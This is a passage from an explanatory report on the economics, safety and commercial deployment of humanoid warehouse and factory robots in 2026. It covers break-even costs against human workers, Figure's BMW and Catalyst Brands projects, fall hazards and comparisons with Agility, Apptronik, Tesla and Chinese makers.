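Suppose a station uses three robots, as in San Jose, at $100,000 each, and they last three years. If the station runs nonstop, it operates for 26,280 hours, and the robots cost $300,000 ÷ 26,280 = $11.42 an hour. If it runs 40 hours a week, the same $300,000 is spread over only 6,240 hours, and the cost rises to $48 an hour.

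Human sorters are paid only when the station is open. Median pay for US hand labourers and material movers was about $18.38 an hour in May 2025, according to government figures cited in *Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026). Sankar, an investor, estimates that payroll taxes and benefits, or an agency's markup, raise this to $24 to $28. The calculations below use $26.

This estimate also assumes that maintenance costs 10% of the robots' purchase price each year and that a technician, at $45 an hour with benefits, spends six minutes on the station for every hour it runs. That adds $30,000 a year for three robots, plus $4.50 per operating hour. Electricity is left out because it costs only a few cents an hour.

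Owning and maintaining the robots costs $130,000 a year, and technicians add $4.50 per operating hour. A worker costs $26 an hour, so the robots save $21.50 for each hour the station runs and break even at about 6,050 hours a year. That is 116 hours a week, or nearly three full-time shifts. The calculation assumes that robots and people do the same amount of work per hour, which is fair for this belt, where the two were within a few per cent of each other.

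#### Using a published price

Figure doesn't seem to have published a price for the Figure 03, but Agility has published one for Digit. A customer pays $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). That totals $400,000 over the five years Agility expects a robot to last. Sankar also found a sale of five robots for $1,050,000 in Agility's filing, which supports the list price.

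Digit moves totes and has gripper-like hands, so it couldn't simply take over the job in San Jose, but its price is a better guide than a round number. The table applies both prices to one station with its own three robots and to ten stations sharing 13 robots, the fewest that would keep every station running. All costs include maintenance and the technician, and the Digit rows also include deployment.

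| Robots and price | Cost per station-hour at 40 hours a week | Cost per station-hour, nonstop | Hours a week to match a $26 worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for one station, $100,000 each | $67 | $19 | 116 |
| 13 for ten stations, $100,000 each | $32 | $11 | 50 |
| Three for one station, Digit's price | $120 | $32 | Never |
| 13 for ten stations, Digit's price | $55 | $16 | 93 |

At Digit's price, a station with its own three robots would cost more than a worker even if it ran around the clock. Sharing robots between stations lowers the cost more than halving their price would, because a lone station's robots spend most of their time on chargers. Humanoids are therefore a much better buy for a large centre with many stations than for a small one.

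The $100,000 price may be optimistic. Sankar reports that the parts for a Digit cost Agility about $150,000, which the company hopes to cut to $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year. Figure was building 60 to 70 robots a week in May, or more than 3,000 a year, so a $100,000 price is conceivable if its costs have fallen similarly.

A robot's lifetime affects the break-even point nearly as much as its price. If the $100,000 robots lasted five years instead of three, a single station would break even at about 80 hours a week instead of 116. But even with a three-year life, each robot would have to work about 6,000 hours at the belt. During the run, each averaged 67 hours if three robots shared the work equally.

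#### Agility's own calculation

Agility's comparison is more favourable because it assumes a worker who costs $30.50 an hour and a robot that works 120 hours a week. Agility estimates that a customer would recover the purchase price in about 1.1 years, but 虎嗅网 notes that this leaves out deployment and the yearly fee. Including both, with the other assumptions unchanged, raises the payback period to 1.4 years. If the robot works only 40 hours a week, the payback period is eight years, which is longer than the robot's expected life.

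Customers can also lease a Digit for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, calculates that this comes to about $17 an hour for a 120-hour week and $51 for a 40-hour week. The lease breaks even with Agility's $30.50-an-hour worker at 68 hours a week. Against a $26-an-hour worker, the break-even point would be 79 hours, or 96 with the same technician time as above. Rojas also notes that Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. If it works at half a person's pace, these hourly costs double.

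#### Rejected packages and spare hours

None of these calculations includes packages that the scanner can't read. At the older robot's 94.4% success rate, fetching every reject by hand would take a worker 36 minutes of each hour and add about $15 to the hourly cost. The cheapest estimate for a lone station, $19 an hour running nonstop, would then rise well above the cost of a person. Cameras on the other sides of the belt would read most labels the robot left facing the wrong way. At roughly $2,350 each, the price of those in the Amazon project, they would pay for themselves within months.

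To break even, a lone station that runs 40 hours a week would need another 76 hours of useful work a week for its three $100,000 robots. An induction arm can do nothing else when the belt is empty, but a humanoid might fill those hours if it had a reliable policy for a second job and the site needed that job done at night. This is currently the weakest part of the case for humanoids, because Figure has shown its robots doing several jobs but hasn't published a warehouse trial in which the same robots switch between them to fill a week.

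#### How much a centre could pay for an arm

Plus One's reports give no price for its system, but the same method can be used to estimate what a customer could afford. A system that sorts 2,488 parcels an hour, with enough parcels to keep it busy, replaces about two people, who would cost $52 an hour. After paying $4.50 for a technician and $1 for the remote crew chief, the customer saves $46.50 an hour. Over five years of 40-hour weeks, that is about $480,000 to cover purchase, installation and maintenance. If there is only enough work for one person, the budget falls to about $210,000.

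Three Digit humanoids at list price would cost $1.2 million over the same five years. So a busy centre would probably do best with arms and more cameras, and a small one open for a single shift would probably do best to keep its staff. Humanoids are more likely to suit sites that work long hours across many stations, none busy enough to justify an arm.

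## Paid humanoid work and competition between makers in 2026

Five days after the run ended, Figure AI announced a warehouse customer, the American clothing group Catalyst Brands. Figure's robots had already spent most of 2025 at a BMW car factory, and they returned there for a different job in June 2026. Working for a customer is a harder test than sorting packages on a looped belt, even at a slower pace, because the customer's deliveries or production line depends on the robots.

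### What a customer site needs

In San Jose, a package that a robot put down badly came round again. But in a parcel centre, some packages shouldn't go on the belt, such as a leaking box, a bag with no label or two mailers stuck together. The robot has to recognise these and set them aside, often in a different place for each fault. If one package in 500 were like this (a hypothetical rate), a station running at the San Jose pace would get about 60 a day. One person could deal with the rejects from many stations, as long as the robots didn't get stuck on them.

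A customer's robot also has to exchange information with the software that runs the warehouse. It has to stop when the sorter ahead of it stops, report its own faults and follow changes in priority.

Catalyst Brands (2026) plans to start Figure's robots on the Joey Pouch system at its distribution centre in Reno, Nevada, which handles induction, sorting and packing under computer control. In a typical pouch sorter, each item travels in its own pouch on an overhead track, and software records which pouch holds which item so that it can retrieve them in the right order. If a robot puts two shirts in one pouch, however neatly, a shopper gets the wrong parcel.

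The customer will also want an agreed level of uptime. At a station that runs around the clock, 99% uptime allows about 14 minutes of downtime a day. If the mean time between failures is 67 hours, the lower bound that a failure-free 200-hour run supports, the supplier would have to get the station working again in an average of 41 minutes or less. A spare robot makes that easy unless the broken one is blocking the chute.

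The contract should also define "up" by a minimum number of readable packages per hour and a maximum number of interventions per shift, so that a robot that keeps resetting doesn't count as up just because it is switched on.

### Safety near a robot that can fall

The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut its power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then brakes and stays in place, but a two-legged robot falls over, so the emergency stop can itself endanger people nearby.

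If a robot the size of the Figure 03, 1.70 metres tall and 60 kilograms, toppled like a stiff pole, a rough calculation puts the speed of its head at about 7 metres a second when it hit the floor. The fall would release about 500 joules, as much as a five-kilogram box dropped from ten metres. Starting from a slight lean, the robot would land in just over a second, leaving a person nearby little time to step back.

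A safer stop would have the robot put down its load and crouch or kneel before the power goes off. The robot would have to keep its balance while doing this, which in the Figure 03 depends on a neural network called System 0. Safety engineers usually prefer emergency functions simple enough to test exhaustively, such as a hard-wired circuit, and a neural network is much harder to test that way. A controlled stop also wouldn't help if the fault were in the network or the computer running it.

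Safety standards have been slow to cover humanoids. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was developed around arms on fixed bases, though it was revised in 2025. That year, the International Organization for Standardization was also developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability. Without an established standard for such robots, a maker and its customer must decide for themselves how far away people should stand and what a safe stop looks like, then persuade insurers and regulators that they got it right.

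The simplest precaution is to keep people out of reach of a falling robot. This requires a circle with a radius of 1.7 metres, or about nine square metres, and more if the robot falls with its arms stretched out or a box in its hands. A heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem, which is one reason several makers combine a human-shaped upper body with wheels.

Modern Robotics reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". He also alleges that Figure cancelled a project to certify its emergency stop to save time, according to an online profile of Adcock. Figure denies the allegations and has said that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. No court has ruled on the claims at trial.

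### The Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's longest documented work for a customer was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The Figure 02 robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Figure says that over 11 months it worked for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 BMW X3 cars.

The job had three targets:

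| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 seconds of loading |
| Accuracy | All three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles in a shift |
| Interventions | None per shift |

The robot had about two seconds to place each part within five millimetres of its correct position. A ten-hour shift fits 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so even at 99% accuracy about four would go wrong. The robot would have to correct those errors itself to finish the shift without an intervention.

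Figure doesn't say how often the robot met these targets. At three parts a car, the 90,000 parts it loaded make 30,000 cycles over 1,250 hours, or one every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84. The robot may have been slower than its target on average, or it may have kept to the target while it had work and spent over 500 hours waiting, perhaps because the line had stopped or no car was ready. Telling which would require a log of cycle times.

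At ten hours a day, five days a week, 1,250 hours is 25 weeks, so a little under six of the 11 months were full production. This fits Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime" and suggests that the company spent much of the remaining time setting up and testing.

#### The dispute over the "fleet"

Adcock publicly described more extensive work than BMW did. In February 2025, he wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson, Steve Wilson, told Fortune's Jason Del Rey that only one robot worked at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. It moved to live production some time in March. Wilson wouldn't say whether the plant had more than one robot.

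Del Rey published his article in April, after Figure declined to answer his questions. Adcock replied that it contained "mischaracterizations and downright lies" and threatened a defamation claim, according to *figure ai*, an online profile of the company. The profile reports no sign that a lawsuit followed. Two months later, Adcock avoided questions about the BMW deal on stage at a Bloomberg conference (Temkin, 2025, *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage*).

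Assembly Magazine (2025) later supplied the missing number, reporting that two robots completed the pilot. According to the summary by 周 (2026) in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, an October 2026 Forbes profile of Adcock also described one robot working while another was on site so that they could take turns charging. This probably explains the idle second robot in one of Figure's videos, which Del Rey wondered might be a "marketing prop".

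Both sides were partly right. The robots did real work on real cars, and the final totals are much higher than a publicity exercise would need. But when Adcock wrote of a fleet in February 2025, only one robot at a time was practising, after hours. He said "This isn't a test" when he announced the move to live production, but BMW later called the whole project a pilot.

#### What Figure learned

The deployment also revealed that the Figure 02's forearm was a weak point, which a 200-hour run might not have revealed. The forearm had to fit three joints into a small space without overheating, and a circuit board inside it passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the Figure 03, the company removed the board and the cables that flexed with the wrist and connected each motor's controller directly to the main computer.

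The robots on the livestream benefited from that change, which also shows why a long pilot at one station is useful even if the robot saves the customer no money.

### The Figure 03 and parts sequencing

BMW announced the next project on 25 June 2026, five weeks after the livestream ended. The Figure 03's job is parts sequencing, which means putting components in the order the assembly line will need them. Consecutive cars on the line can have different options, so the next part in the worker's trolley has to be the right version for the next car.

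According to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot picks them out and places them in a sequencing trolley. The trolley goes to a collection point, and from there an automated tugger train or a transport robot takes the parts to the assembly workers.

Like the San Jose job, the first half of this one involves taking jumbled objects from a container and placing them in a particular way. But sequencing also requires putting each part in the correct slot, whereas the robot in San Jose didn't have to account for a parcel's destination. If each trolley holds 20 parts and the robot places 99% of parts correctly, about 18% of trolleys would contain at least one mistake. To fill 99% of trolleys without a mistake, it would need to place 99.95% of parts correctly, or have a way to catch its errors before the trolley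 leaves.

The work also makes more use of the robot's legs. The robot steps from place to place while holding thin-walled parts in both hands, and pulls a heavy metal cart on caster wheels. Figure calls the job "structurally infeasible" for fixed automation or a six-axis arm. An arm bolted to the floor couldn't pull the cart, but the task doesn't strictly require legs, because an arm on a wheeled base might be able to do it, and BMW already has transport robots for the cart's next trip.

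It is unclear how much of this work the robots were doing. Figure called its video the "first demonstration" of the Figure 03 on a logistics task at the plant, but did not say how many robots were working or for how many hours. BMW said that development was continuing at both Spartanburg and Figure. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes the project as a test. Four robots appear in the video, but according to 周, BMW told Forbes that only one of them did the work. Five to ten Figure employees were also there to help the filming go smoothly.

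Those employees were present for a film shoot, so their number doesn't show how many people the robot needs on an ordinary day. Still, the video is poor evidence of four robots at work, and Figure would have avoided another argument over the size of its fleet by stating the number of robots.

BMW is also trying other robots. In December 2025, it tested AEON, a wheeled humanoid made by Hexagon, at its plant in Leipzig, Germany. It planned a further test from April 2026 and a pilot from the summer, in which AEON would help assemble high-voltage batteries and make components. The jobs are too different for AEON to compete directly with the Figure 03, but BMW will be able to compare how much supervision each robot needs and whether legs are worth the extra trouble.

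### Whether the run led to a logistics customer

The Catalyst announcement came on 26 May, soon after the livestream. Catalyst owns JCPenney, Brooks Brothers and other clothing brands. It has about 60,000 employees and $9 billion in revenue, according to Koetsier's *Figure Humanoid Robots Get Jobs With JCPenney, Aéropostale, Brooks Brothers*.

There is little sign that the run won the contract. Neither company mentioned it in its announcement, and large firms rarely agree on a warehouse deployment within five days. The two were also already connected through Brookfield, an investment company that owns half of Catalyst and invested in Figure's 2025 funding round. Talks had probably begun well before the stream, though its popularity may have helped.

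The shared investor makes the deal weaker evidence of demand. Brookfield gains if Figure's valuation rises, so it has an incentive to encourage the partnership, and an unconnected retailer would have no such incentive. But Catalyst still has to run the Reno distribution centre, which it spent $40 million upgrading in 2024, so it won't want robots that slow operations there.

The two announcements also suggest different stages of progress. Figure AI's *Figure Signs Agreement with Catalyst Brands to Scale Humanoid Operations* describes the robots as "seamlessly integrating" into the centre and claims that humanoids are the only machines that can do so. Catalyst describes an initial phase in which the companies will "identify the optimal use cases". Catalyst's description is more plausible for a new site, where the robots would need training on pouches and clothing rather than boxes and padded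 envelopes.

A parcel carrier would have been a more natural customer for the package sorting shown in San Jose. 周 reports that investors valued Figure highly in 2025 partly because of robot fleets for two large customers, BMW and the delivery company UPS, but that neither fleet was in place. In December 2026, Modern Robotics still listed only BMW and Catalyst as customers and noted that Figure had published few deployment numbers. The run may still help Figure win a carrier's business, but there was no public sign of this more than six months later.

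### Production and the Figure 04

Figure has built robots much faster than it has placed them with customers. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports from a company meeting that Figure had made its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November 2026, and that the model costs 90% less than the Figure 02. If Figure passes the saving on to customers, the $100,000 price assumed in the earlier cost estimates would be more realistic.

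The total is lower than Adcock's May figures would suggest. At 60 to 70 robots a week, Figure would have built 1,500 to 1,750 in the 25 weeks from his Bloomberg interview to the meeting, not counting earlier robots. Either production slowed after May, or the company had passed 1,000 well before it announced it. Adcock's later phrase, "well over a thousand", fits both explanations.

Most of these robots seem to be at Figure. Adcock placed them on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, so the company has more humanoids than employees. Figure can use them there to collect training data and test software, but they don't earn anything from customers. He also said BotQ, Figure's factory, could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate. That is around 770 a week, roughly 12 times the rate he gave in May, and Figure would need far more customers than it has named to justify building that many.

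Adcock may be expecting those customers to be households. He said in a November interview that he hoped to have a robot doing several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he wouldn't promise it. Figure has also signed a computing deal worth an initial $3.5 billion with the cloud company Nscale, which Adcock presented as a step towards a robot in every home. A parcel company might reasonably wonder how much attention Figure's engineers would give its station.

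Figure's next robot, the Figure 04, is fully designed but has no public launch date. Adcock calls it the "iPhone 1 version of humanoids". Its new hand reportedly contains more actuators, the motors that move its joints, than an entire robot, and reportedly tracks its fingertips to within about a millimetre. Finer control might help with flat mailers, but more motors mean more parts that can fail, and the Figure 02's crowded forearm caused considerable trouble at BMW.

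Frequent new models are a problem for buyers. Figure retired its Figure 02 fleet soon after the Figure 03 appeared, whereas the cost estimates above are based on a robot lasting three to five years. A customer that rents avoids some of this risk, since the supplier has to replace an outdated machine, but the customer may still have to repeat its safety checks and trials for each new model.

### How rivals compare

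The most useful way to compare makers is by how much work their robots have done for customers. Few companies publish this in the same form, but the available numbers are more informative than the companies' videos.

| Maker | Robots | Published work at customer sites | Latest commercial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure AI | Over 1,000 Figure 03s built | 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts at BMW | Agreement with Catalyst Brands, May 2026 |
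| Agility | Five sold in one known order | Over 100,000 totes at a GXO warehouse by late 2025 | Repeat order from GXO, October 2026 |
| Apptronik | Up to 1,000 planned for GXO | Trials still to succeed | Agreement with GXO, November 2026 |
| AGIBOT | Over 5,000 built by the end of 2025 | 64,828 tasks in six days at a tablet factory | Continued factory deployment in June 2026 |

#### Agility and Apptronik

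Agility has the strongest evidence that a customer found a humanoid useful. *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that GXO, which runs warehouses for other companies, was the first to deploy Agility's Digit robot commercially and has since bought more. The repeat order is stronger evidence than the first because GXO had already seen how often Digit needed help and what it cost to run.

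The business is still tiny. Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was reportedly just $174,362, less than the $200,000 list price of a single Digit and about what three or four robots would bring in from six months' rent. The known sale of five robots for just over $1 million is worth six times that amount, so one order can greatly change the company's revenue at this stage. Investors were buying Agility's shares, which began trading on Nasdaq in early November 2026, in the hope of future sales.

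GXO is also working with Apptronik, a Texas company that makes the Apollo humanoid. They plan to place up to 1,000 Apollos in warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO would pay for the robots through a Robotics-as-a-Service contract instead of buying them.

A deployment of 1,000 Apptronik robots would be large for the industry. At the $8,500 a month that Agility charges for a Digit, they would cost GXO $102 million a year, though Apptronik's price may be quite different. GXO could end up with far fewer, because 1,000 is the maximum and GXO isn't committed to taking any until the trials succeed.

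GXO's approach is sensible for a buyer, because the company can test Digit and Apollo in its own buildings, compare how many interventions each needs and expand whichever does better. Impressive hardware won't be enough for Figure to win a warehouse contract, since its rivals will have records from similar sites.

#### Tesla and Boston Dynamics

Tesla, one of the best-known makers, is harder to place in this comparison. Elon Musk promised in November 2026 to show an authentic demonstration of its Optimus robot within a month or two, according to Modern Robotics. Tesla can use its own car factories as a first customer, so it does not need to win contracts, but this also leaves outsiders with no paying customer to ask about the results.

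Boston Dynamics has a similar advantage because the carmaker Hyundai owns it. As of January 2026, Hyundai planned to put the Atlas humanoid to work on parts sequencing at its plant in Georgia from 2028. BMW is trying the Figure 03 on the same kind of work, so Figure could gain two years of factory experience before Atlas starts. Figure will keep that lead only if the robot at Spartanburg moves from demonstrations to regular shifts.

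Humanoid robots were still slower than people in car plants in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Three months earlier, the robots in San Jose had nearly matched a fast human, but they worked at a fixed station, with light packages and no cart to pull.

#### Chinese makers

Chinese companies lead on volume. AGIBOT announced its 5,000th robot in December 2025, almost a year before Figure's 1,000th Figure 03. AGIBOT's total includes wheeled machines and smaller models, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Many of its customers are laboratories, universities and entertainers, who don't need a robot to work a full shift.

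AGIBOT's deployment in a tablet factory and the China Post trial in Guangzhou are more relevant to Figure, because the robots there handle a customer's own goods without needing legs. If wheels or a fixed base are good enough for most stations, these makers can sell a simpler machine. Figure's legs would then be an advantage mainly where there are steps or narrow gaps, or for jobs like pulling a cart. Adcock has called "the collective China" Figure's closest competitor, which seems fair.

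### Effects on warehouse jobs

Too few humanoids are in paid work to measure their effect on warehouse employment. The largest plan described here, GXO's for 1,000 Apollos, gives an idea of how big that effect could become. Keeping one station running day and night takes about 1.3 robots or roughly four full-time workers. If GXO eventually received all 1,000 robots, ran every station nonstop and got human speed from each robot, they could do the work of around 3,200 people after four years, roughly 2% of its workforce of about 150,000. If the stations ran for only one shift a day, the robots would do the work of fewer than 1,000 people.

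Customers say the robots will relieve staff rather than replace them. BMW wants to use them for monotonous, physically awkward or dangerous tasks. Catalyst expects its employees to move to "higher-value work" and says the project will create career pathways. Neither company has said how many people will change jobs or what the new jobs will be. Employers have an obvious reason to describe automation this way, but the claim could still be true at a site that is growing or struggles to find staff.

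Temporary workers are probably the most exposed. Catalyst says the agreement will help it "manage seasonality", and warehouses generally meet the Christmas peak by hiring people for a few weeks. An employer can hire fewer temporary workers without dismissing anyone, so the effect wouldn't appear in layoff announcements. However, a robot needed only in December is very expensive per hour, and other retailers will want extra robots in the same month.

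Records from Reno could eventually show how the robots affect human work there. The useful figures would be the hours that permanent and agency staff work per 1,000 items, before and after the robots arrive, and the hours that technicians spend looking after the robots. If the centre handles more items, total employment could stay the same even if each item takes less human work.
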